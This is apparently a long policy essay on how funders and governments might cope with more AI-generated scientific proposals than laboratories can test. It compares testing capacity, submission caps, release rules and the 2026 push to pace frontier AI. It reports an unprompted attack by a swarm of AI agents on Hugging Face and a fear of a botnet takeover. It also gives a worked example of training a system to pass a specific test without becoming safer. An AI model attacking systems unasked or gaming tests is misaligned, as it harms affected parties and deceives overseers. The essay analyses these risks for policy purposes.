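The strictest new American rule, issued by the White House on 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The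 policy takes full effect in October 2027.

A university that uses federal life-science grants to run a biology laboratory will have to follow this policy when it buys DNA. But the duties NTI describes apply to buying genetic material and the machines that make it, so they don't determine which experiments a remote user may run on material the laboratory already has.

The US policy on synthetic DNA exempts privately funded laboratories and individuals. Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in Science, also point out that the policy does not cover DNA machines already in use and gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology a lot of work without guaranteed funding.

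A separate US policy from July 2026 covers high-risk life-science research. It makes researchers, their institutions and federal agencies responsible for identifying and managing the most serious risks before the government awards money, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. This suits an ordinary grant, where the applicant describes the experiments in advance, but it is harder to apply to a shared laboratory because users will propose most of their experiments years after the award.

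NSF's announcement of its cloud-laboratory awards promises remote access and rapid publication but doesn't mention screening users or limiting AI agents. The award conditions may cover both, so a funder should ask to see them before adding money to a node. The Cloud LAB Act would require NSF to plan for biosecurity from the start and to appoint an advisory board to recommend safeguards against misuse, but it leaves the safeguards to be decided later.

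Congress is also considering bills that would extend DNA screening beyond federal grantees. One of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). California has a similar bill.

Many DNA companies follow a common screening protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Gammack, a supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the law should require screening, because companies that skip it can win the orders that careful ones refuse. CNAS (2024) reported that most cloud laboratories screened orders for malicious activity but some did not.

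The UK government issued voluntary screening guidance for synthetic DNA in 2024. British law does require laboratories to assess the risks of work with genetically modified organisms and to notify the regulator before starting the riskier kinds. Those rules were written mainly to prevent accidents, so they offer less protection against a customer who lies. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, but its first projects are to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

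Export controls apply when work crosses a border. Brockmann and colleagues explain that a user in the European Union may need a licence to send a listed pathogen or chemical to a cloud laboratory abroad, and that the laboratory may need one to send samples or technical data back. Early research results are often exempt, and many new companies don't know the rules.

National rules also leave foreign suppliers free to skip screening. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American standards anyway to keep selling to American customers.

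### When test results make AI systems more capable

NSF expects its network to improve AI as well as use it. Its announcement says that experiments at the nodes "will in turn inform advances in AI systems", and an NSF official describes a cycle in which experimental data drives the next set of hypotheses. This is a sensible goal for a science agency, but it means that a safety funder who pays for checking AI-generated proposals may also speed up the generation of new ones.

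Better AI systems make fewer mistakes, but people may then rely on them more. In the earlier example, people want to act on 80 proposals a month and laboratories can test 50, which leaves 30 untested. If 20% of those are harmful, people act on six harmful proposals a month. Suppose test results then help developers halve that share to 10%, but the system's better reputation leads people to want to act on 150 proposals. Laboratories then leave 100 untested, and people act on ten harmful ones. The improvement reduces harm only if people want to act on fewer than 110 proposals a month.

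Developers can also train a system to pass a particular test without making its proposals safe. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds, 200 of them toxic, and a laboratory test catches 160 of those. The other 40 pass along with the 800 safe ones. The developer then trains the system on the results until it proposes only the kinds of compound that pass. In the next batch of 1,000, every compound passes, which makes the system look much better, but about 48 are toxic and the test catches none of them.

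The laboratory could catch some of those 48 with a different toxicity test whose results the developer has never seen. Testers should therefore keep some methods and samples out of the training data.

Data that is mainly about a test's accuracy helps people who check AI-generated proposals more than it helps developers improve the systems that generate them. Results from samples with known answers, or from the same sample at two laboratories, show how often a test is wrong but give little guidance on what to design next. Thousands of measurements of slightly different enzymes are far more useful to a developer. Checking one claim about an enzyme takes far fewer runs than a search like OpenAI and Ginkgo's for cheaper protein production. A funder who pays only for checks will therefore usually give developers much less training data than one who pays for a general discovery laboratory.

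Some data can be used to cause harm as well as to prevent it. Toxicity measurements can teach an AI system to avoid harmful compounds and help a regulator spot them, but someone could also use them to look for poisons. A laboratory can allow only vetted researchers to access the most sensitive biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of data.

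Restricting data would deprive other scientists of the raw measurements they need to find mistakes, as they did with A-Lab. It would also conflict with the case for publishing failures and with NSF's plan to release results quickly, and it would not stop companies such as Lila Sciences from producing training data in their own laboratories. A reasonable compromise is to publish most results in full, delay the details of tests that the programme will use again, and permanently restrict only data that could help someone cause serious harm.

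### When faster testing attracts more proposals

New laboratory capacity could fill up because it attracts more proposals, just as a new road can fill with traffic because it persuades more people to drive, an effect called induced demand. If a test takes two weeks instead of seven months, developers may submit ideas they would previously have dropped.

Suppose a funder adds 30 tests a month to close the gap between 80 proposals and 50 tests. If every two extra tests attract one extra proposal, 15 more proposals arrive and the gap shrinks to 15 instead of closing. The capacity needed to close it is:

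extra tests needed = original shortage ÷ (1 − new proposals per extra test)

Suppose there are 30 more proposals than the funder can test. If each extra test attracts an average of 0.5 new proposals, the funder needs 60 extra tests to close the gap. If each attracts 0.8, it needs 150. If each attracts one or more, adding tests never closes the gap.

AI makes this more plausible because writing another proposal now takes almost no effort. Tomašev and colleagues expect automated idea generation to shift the backlog to laboratory testing unless institutions change how they handle the extra proposals. But their argument is about ideas becoming easier to generate, which could overwhelm a laboratory even if it never became faster.

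Evidence from other facilities on whether queues return after a laboratory expands is indirect. As genome sequencing became cheaper, researchers took on projects that the old prices had ruled out. UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced the genomes of almost all its 500,000 participants. This shows that people buy more measurements when the price falls, but not that queues return when capacity grows. The Spallation Neutron Source is heavily oversubscribed, but that alone can't show whether earlier expansions attracted the requests.

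A returning backlog can be a good sign. In the earlier example, 30 people a month gave up waiting and acted without a test. If faster testing brings them back, the queue grows but the risk falls. A funder should therefore ask new applicants whether they would have gone ahead without the test or dropped the idea. The answer separates the people the programme is meant to reach, who would have gone ahead, from induced demand.

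The main control is to reserve time for safety-relevant tests so that routine proposals can't crowd them out. A laboratory that runs 80 tests a month might hold back ten slots for urgent cases and release any unused ones a week beforehand. Applicants will learn to describe everything as urgent and safety-relevant, so the people who estimate expected losses should assign the reserved slots. They should also check afterwards whether anyone was about to act on the proposals they chose.

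## Restricting what AI systems generate or what people may use unchecked

Instead of paying for more tests, a funder or government could try to restrict AI proposals or their use in three ways, which people often confuse. With AI-designed fire-resistant coatings, for example, a *queue limit* caps how many coatings each company may send to a test laboratory. A *release rule* forbids builders to use a coating until it has passed a fire test. A *slowdown* delays or limits the AI systems, so that they design fewer coatings or take longer to improve.

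Only the release rule directly stops a builder from putting an untested coating on an apartment block. A company turned away by a queue limit can still sell its coating, and a slowdown doesn't affect coatings that AI systems have already designed.

### Limits on submissions

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has considered at most six grant applications a year from any one investigator. Only training and conference grants are exempt, according to Ohio State University. NIH explained in the Federal Register (2025) that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications, which could unfairly strain the review process. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. UCSF requires its researchers to certify that their ideas are their own, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

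The cap probably removed few applications at first, because NIH described the share from such heavy applicants as relatively low. If 980 investigators submit two applications each in a year and another 20 submit ten each, a cap of six removes 80 of the 2,160 applications, or less than 4%. The cap is more useful as insurance against a surge in applications, because those 1,000 investigators can submit at most 6,000 a year, however good AI becomes at writing them.

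arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, restricted certain kinds of paper instead of counting them. Its announcement of 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025), says that computer scientists must get review articles and position papers through peer review at a journal or conference before submitting them. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, though arXiv could extend the rule to other fields, according to The Decoder. 404 Media reports that arXiv blamed a flood of papers that AI had made quick to write, and described the change mainly as stricter enforcement of old rules.

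This restriction protects arXiv's volunteer moderators by shifting the work to journal and conference reviewers, most of whom are also unpaid. The total amount of checking falls only if some authors give up. Those authors may include researchers who have written a useful review article but don't want to spend a year in peer review, while less scrupulous authors could add a trivial experiment and call the result a research paper.

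The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, went further and stopped paying outsiders to report security flaws. They had run this reward program, known as a bug bounty, since April 2019. In LWN's *Stenberg*, curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, describes false reports that took a long time to disprove and a serious toll on the people handling them. The project stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026. It announced that people could report bugs without payment through GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

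Stenberg had tried milder measures. LWN reports that he added a form asking people whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day under a new account. NIH's cap is harder to evade because few people can invent an investigator with a university post, although a laboratory could still name a colleague as the nominal leader.

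Ending the bounty also removed a reward for good work. According to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a post on the blog mjtsai, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted bug reports that had led to corrections.

A refundable deposit might have discouraged bad reports while keeping more of the good ones. Suppose an AI-written report costs $1 to produce, a bounty pays $1,000, and a false report has a 1% chance of fooling the developers. Each false report earns its sender $9 on average. If the sender had to deposit $20 and lost it when the report turned out to be false, each false report would instead lose about $11 on average. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time would lose an average of only $4 in deposits per report and still expect to earn far more than that. However, even a $20 deposit would put off some volunteers, especially in poorer countries.

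None of these limits was designed to pick out proposals that could hurt someone. In the earlier example, a laboratory that tested 50 of 1,000 proposals at random reached only about four of the 80 that people intended to act on. If a queue limit turns away half of all proposals regardless of their use, about 40 of the 80 remain among the 500 left, and testing 50 at random still reaches only about four. If the limit instead turned away 500 proposals that nobody planned to use, the laboratory would test about eight of the 80. A funder who wants a queue limit to improve safety should therefore ask applicants who will use their proposal and when.

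### Drug approval as a release rule

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid version of an antibacterial drug without testing whether the liquid was poisonous. The liquid poisoned and killed more than 100 people. The law didn't require such a test. The next year, Congress required companies to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

That law helped keep thalidomide off the American market. The drug was on sale in Europe by the late 1950s and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, and the company never got approval. Meanwhile, the company gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, which the rules for investigational drugs then allowed, and some American children were harmed too. In 1962, Congress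 tightened those rules and also required companies to show that new drugs work.

A company has to test a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then usually in three stages of human trials, before the FDA decides whether to approve it. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, even though all of them looked good in earlier tests, much as Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs did in a dish. The company pays for the trials and often runs them, so they are not fully independent, but FDA reviewers can examine the data and refuse approval.

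The main drawback is that patients wait for drugs that work. Suppose companies propose ten drugs. Two would each save 1,000 lives a year, seven do nothing, and one would kill 5,000 people before doctors noticed. Requiring a two-year trial before release would save those 5,000 people, but 4,000 others would die waiting for the drugs that work. If the trial took three years, 6,000 would die waiting, and the rule would do more harm than good. The value of a release rule therefore depends partly on how fast people can do the tests.

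Regulators can reduce this drawback by making exceptions. The FDA lets some seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs outside a trial if they have no good alternative. It can also approve a drug on early evidence, provided the company runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. Both exceptions let some people use a drug before it has been fully tested, so the regulator has to be willing to reverse its decision if the drug fails the test.

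Release rules also favour established companies. A large drug company can pay for several failed trials, whereas a small one may have to sell its only promising drug to a bigger competitor. Often nobody runs a trial of a new use for a cheap old drug, because once the patent has expired, a company that paid for the trial would help its rivals as much as itself. A philanthropist who paid for such a trial could help patients without waiting for the law to change.

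### Where the rule does not reach

The FDA controls which drugs companies may sell and what they may claim about them, but mostly doesn't control how doctors use them. By one widely cited estimate, about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States were for uses the FDA had not approved. Many of these uses help patients, but some have been disastrous.

In the 1980s, many American doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The FDA had approved them for more serious rhythm problems. When researchers later ran a trial in heart attack survivors, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

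AI systems could propose thousands of new uses for approved drugs, each with an explanation as plausible as the one for treating liver fibrosis with vorinostat. Because the drugs are already approved, a doctor could try any of these uses immediately. American companies can also sell dietary supplements without FDA approval. Patients can order drugs online or travel to a country with looser rules, where the FDA has little power over clinics.

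Most AI proposals outside medicine face no comparable rule. A new glue may have to meet chemical safety laws, but a company can usually sell it without any agency confirming that it works. Private organisations can fill some of these gaps. An insurer could refuse to cover a building whose coating has not passed an independent fire test, and a hospital could refuse to pay for an untested use of a drug. These rules are quicker to introduce than laws, but a customer can switch to a less careful insurer.

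A release rule should not apply only to proposals that came from AI. Stenberg's form shows how quickly people stop disclosing their use of AI when disclosure puts them at a disadvantage. An engineer who developed an AI's suggestion over several months might also honestly consider the design their own. A rule that covers every fire-resistant coating removes the need to determine whether AI was involved. It also covers flammable coatings designed by people, which are just as dangerous.

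### When a test result changes nothing

Extra testing reduces risk only if a failed or missing test changes what people do. Suppose people want to act on 80 proposals a month, 16 of them harmful. A test catches 80% of harmful proposals and never rejects a good one. The table shows what happens when laboratories can test 50 proposals a month, chosen at random, and when they can test all 80.

| What people do | Tests a month | Harmful proposals used | Good proposals held up |
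|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the results | 50 | 16 | 0 |
| Ignore the results | 80 | 16 | 0 |
| Drop proposals that fail, but use untested ones | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| Drop proposals that fail, but use untested ones | 80 | 3 | 0 |
| Obey a release rule | 50 | 2 | 24 |
| Obey a release rule | 80 | 3 | 0 |

The extra 30 tests prevent about five harmful uses a month if people drop proposals that fail, but achieve nothing if people ignore the results.

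In the last two rows, adding tests raises the number of harmful proposals in use from two to about three. The test misses a fifth of harmful proposals, so testing more proposals lets a few more of them through. But 24 good proposals a month no longer have to wait. Where people already obey a release rule, extra testing capacity mostly speeds up the release of proposals rather than making it safer.

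People can be slow to respond to negative results even when a regulator is involved. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on early evidence and required another trial to confirm its benefit. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but doctors could keep prescribing the drug until 2023 while the manufacturer contested its removal from the American market.

Before paying for a test, a funder can check whether the result would change what anyone does. It could ask the people planning to use a proposal to commit in writing to what they will do if the proposal fails, or if the result is six months late. If a company says it will launch the product anyway, the test may still be worth funding for a regulator, an insurer or customers who can refuse the product. If nobody would act differently, the money would do more good elsewhere.

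### The campaign to slow AI

In 2026, most of the public argument about restricting AI has been about slowing its development. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. According to Pethokoukis (2026) in *FP! Week In Review #43*, more than a thousand people from the industry signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support.

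In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and being able to slow it down would be a good response. They agree that automation is advancing quickly. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues are less sure how much it will speed up AI progress or how severe the risks will be. They want governments to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one.

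In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further on 12 September and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

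He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian countries. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting" training or technical progress. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

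President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and questioned why industry leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. The administration accepted some outside scrutiny, however. Its voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

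The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require developers of the most capable AI systems to undergo outside audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

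### The pauses of 2026

According to Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI responded to Amodei's September essay by committing to let independent evaluators inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #197* reports that by early December OpenAI had also suggested a way to measure AI progress that could help companies pace it. By then it had also released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

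Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay, which let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

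In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improving AI. The law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, several times longer than Anthropic's own wait. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

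Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Many critics thought they were too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who argues that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the ideas but complained that the one federal bill Anthropic had backed contained none of them.

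### What slowing AI would do about untested proposals

These plans mainly address AI systems that improve themselves or attack computers, rather than doctors and companies acting on untested science. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts using a new model to build better AI. A chemist with access to the model could still ask it for catalysts on the first day. Embedded evaluators would examine the company's safety practices but wouldn't test its model's proposed catalysts in a reactor.

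A broad slowdown could still help indirectly. In the earlier example, doubling AI output raised the number of consequential proposals left untested from 30 to 110 a month. Delaying that doubling by six months would avoid 480 untested uses. If a fifth of those proposals are harmful, the delay prevents 96 harmful uses and postpones 384 good ones. But 30 untested proposals a month would still go into use during the delay, because existing AI systems produce more than the laboratories can test.

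To reduce those 30, governments would have to limit how people run existing AI systems. Companies can cap the use of models on their own computers, but they can't recall open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Blocking particular subjects, such as the design of toxins, is more practical for a company and leaves most science unaffected, but it would not catch an ordinary coating that turns out to be flammable.

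The benefits lost to a slowdown could be large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths, though the cures would still need trials, which AI can't speed up much.

The companies asking for a slowdown may also profit from it. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, points out in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models. Leading developers could save billions in training costs while selling the models they already have, and new rules might fall hardest on cheaper open-weight and Chinese rivals. Their warnings may still be true, but their financial interest is a reason to have someone else write the rules.

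A company could also meet the requirements without making its systems safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that developers could easily game the required risk reports, and finds that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access that companies promised. Two AI Futures Project researchers quoted in Common Dreams fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

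Enforcement is hardest across borders. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times, which argues that China has little reason to accept a limit while it is catching up. Governments would also need a way to check that rivals were obeying an agreement. Fist and colleagues report that no mature technology exists for verifying how other countries use their AI chips, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.

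The United States may have more room to slow down alone than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies waited longer to release new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might barely change. Restricting computing power or automated AI research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they concern which country has the best AI models. Slowing down would not stop a doctor in either country from acting on an untested proposal from last year's model.

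## Comparing the two as ways to reduce risk

A funder who pays for tests and a government that slows AI both aim to have checks in place for the proposals that need them before people act on those proposals. Both approaches are forms of differential development, whose supporters have disagreed for more than 20 years about how much to speed up protective technologies and how much to slow down dangerous ones.

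### Where the idea comes from

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the idea its name. Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and someone will break any ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should be developed before weapons.

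In the same paper, Bostrom proposed something close to independent verification, a public watchdog that could commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they took place. He suggested this because existing reviews often relied on researchers who wanted the experiments to go ahead.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) made this a principle for research funders and regulators, who should influence when technologies arrive so that some can reduce the risks of others. The paper describes three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and Anders Sandberg, one of its authors, gives examples in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology itself, like the locks that stop anyone without a code from using a nuclear weapon. A *defensive technology* reduces the harm from the risky technology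 without modifying it, as seat belts do in cars. A *substitute technology* does the same job with less risk, as solar power can when it replaces coal.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political condition. He favours "defensive acceleration" (d/acc), speeding up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power over them. His examples include indoor air filters and vaccines that any modern hospital could make. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that new technology often repairs the damage done by old technology, as it did with smog, but only because people deliberately work on it. Many independent laboratories publishing their results would fit this philosophy better than a single agency deciding what everyone may use.

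The main objection to differential development is that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber, as Sandberg recounts. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives five examples that well-informed people still argue about. One is a missile shield, which protects a country but may tempt it to strike first. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence in 2002 among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects few people would agree today.

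Nielsen considers flame-retardant building materials a clear case of a technology that reduces risk. But an AI-designed coating that only appears to resist fire makes a building more dangerous, and people can't tell it from one that works until someone tests it. Verification therefore helps with the prediction problem, at least for effects that show up in a test.

Another objection is that protective and dangerous technologies often depend on each other. Developers can use the measurements that expose an AI system's mistakes to train its successor. Some checks also need capable AI. If mathematicians rely on AI systems to translate proofs into Lean, slowing AI also slows the checking. Buterin sees an advantage in such overlaps, arguing in *d/acc* (2025) that the tools that help people survive in one field are often closely related to those that help them thrive.

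### Which kind verification capacity is

Sandberg lists "trustworthy verification methods" among safety technologies, but he means tools for monitoring whether people follow a rule. A laboratory that tests a catalyst doesn't change the AI system that proposed it. When people are free to ignore the result, the laboratory is a defensive technology, like a seat belt that a driver may leave unfastened. If a rule forbids anyone to use the catalyst until it passes, the laboratory is more like the lock on a nuclear weapon.

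Locks can fail if their users resent them. According to Sandberg, the military took years to install the nuclear locks properly after the government required them, and may have set the codes to all zeros. A company that resents a testing requirement could choose the easiest test the rule allows.

The equipment alone may not reduce risk. Bostrom calls a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, and a robot that mixes anything for anyone is close to neutral. It becomes protective through its terms of use, such as who may book it, which claims are tested first and whether users must publish failures. Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and the design of institutions. By that definition, the terms of use are also a technology, and a safety funder should care about them at least as much as about the robot.

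### How long extra capacity lasts

The number of AI proposals will keep growing after a new laboratory opens, so extra capacity only buys time. Suppose proposals double every *T* years and a funder multiplies testing capacity by *k*. After *t* years there are 2^(*t*/*T*) times as many proposals, so

new tested share ÷ old tested share = *k* ÷ 2^(*t*/*T*)

The share falls back to its old level when 2^(*t*/*T*) equals *k*, which happens after

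*T* × log₂(*k*) years

Here log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to *k*. Getting to eight takes three doublings, so eight times the capacity lasts three years if proposals double every year, and six years if they double every two years.

Restoring the old share may not be enough. In the earlier example, people want to act on 80 proposals a month and laboratories can test 50, which leaves 37.5% of consequential proposals untested. To find how long laboratories could test all of them, the funder divides the new capacity by 80 and uses the result in place of *k*. The table assumes every test goes to a consequential proposal.

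| Capacity | Tests a month | Years above the old share, if proposals double every year | Years with all consequential proposals tested, if they double every year | The same, if they double every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 200 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 8 times | 400 | 3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 16 times | 800 | 4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

If laboratories instead chose at random from all 1,000 proposals, 400 tests a month would reach only about 32 of the 80 consequential ones.

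The number of consequential proposals may also grow more slowly than total AI output, because doctors, builders and factories can act on only so many new ideas. If that number grew by 20% a year, 400 tests a month would cover all consequential proposals for almost nine years, even if total AI output doubled every year. A funder should therefore plan for the number of proposals people want to use.

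Construction delays can use up most of the benefit. If eight times the capacity takes two years to open and proposals double every year, the share of proposals tested will first fall to a quarter of today's level. Once the new capacity opens, the share will stay above today's level for only one year, and laboratories will be able to test every consequential proposal only during about the first four months. Outsiders may have to wait about two years to use the National Science Foundation's (NSF's) cloud laboratories.

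Keeping up permanently would require capacity to grow every year, though tests would probably get cheaper as it grew. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles. If tests followed the same pattern and their number doubled every year, spending would still have to rise by about 60% a year (2 × 0.8 = 1.6), or more than tenfold in five years.

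By the same formula, a slowdown that doubles *T* has the same effect as squaring *k*. If proposals doubled every two years instead of every year, eight times the capacity would last as long as 64 times the capacity would have. But delaying new models might not slow the growth in proposals if people run existing models more often.

### Is slowing AI futile?

Catalini and colleagues call slowing automation "a futile goal given the incentives across firms and nations". They think no government can credibly cap what AI systems can do or fully contain effects that cross borders. They would rather make checking cheaper, but they mostly mean people reviewing the work of AI agents. Their argument doesn't automatically extend to laboratories, because testing a catalyst requires equipment that checking an agent's purchase orders doesn't.

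In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, the Institute for Progress accepts a related criticism, that AI safety proposals often rely on "brittle, top-down control", such as requiring a licence for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Buterin gives the example of SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers began spending more on running their models and less on training them. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

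Funding protective technology requires much less agreement than restraint does. Sandberg points out that restraint needs every developer to cooperate, because a harmful technology can go ahead if just one of them misjudges it. A single funder who sees the value of a protective technology can be enough for it to go ahead.

Supporters of funding first also argue that slowing AI could lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. IFP cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. If slowing AI delayed all of them by six months, about 1.8 million more people would die.

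These are good arguments against trying to stop AI development, but they are much weaker against controlling how people use the results. In Sandberg's review of past bans, the successful ones tended to involve large, visible facilities, a technology few people wanted, or a single body that made and enforced the decision. Bans tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in private, had strong reasons to want it, or answered to many authorities. A worldwide limit on AI would face most of these problems, but a city that requires fire tests for coatings would face few, because buildings are easy to inspect and one office can refuse a permit.

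A restriction can also be useful even if some people get around it. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed partial bans too quickly, and compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Even IFP notes that nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than most experts expected. A fire rule can tolerate far more cheating than a ban on a contagious virus, because builders who ignore the rule endanger their own buildings, while one laboratory that ignores the ban could endanger everyone.

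Catalini and colleagues support some restrictions themselves. They want companies to provide financial guarantees for their more autonomous AI agents, in proportion to the harm those agents could do. A company that can't afford the guarantee couldn't legally deploy the agent. They also acknowledge that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks.

### Is building capacity too slow?

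Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from the AI safety community. The critics agreed that people could build all the defences they wanted in 50 years. But they argued that AI as capable as humans might be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, so the world would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies.

In reply, Buterin supported legal liability, particularly for people who use AI systems. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve them every week.

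The criticism applies to laboratories too, because they can take years to open. Some harms happen before any test could prevent them. For example, an AI-designed virus could escape from the laboratory that makes it for testing, or a patient could take a dangerous combination of drugs minutes after an AI system suggests it. Test results may also help developers build more capable AI systems.

IFP recommends different approaches for cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new AI capability about as quickly as attackers, so speeding up defences may be enough. In biology, a pandemic could spread faster than people can distribute vaccines or install equipment to disinfect the air. IFP therefore wants to restrict access to some biological tools as well, starting with better screening of DNA orders.

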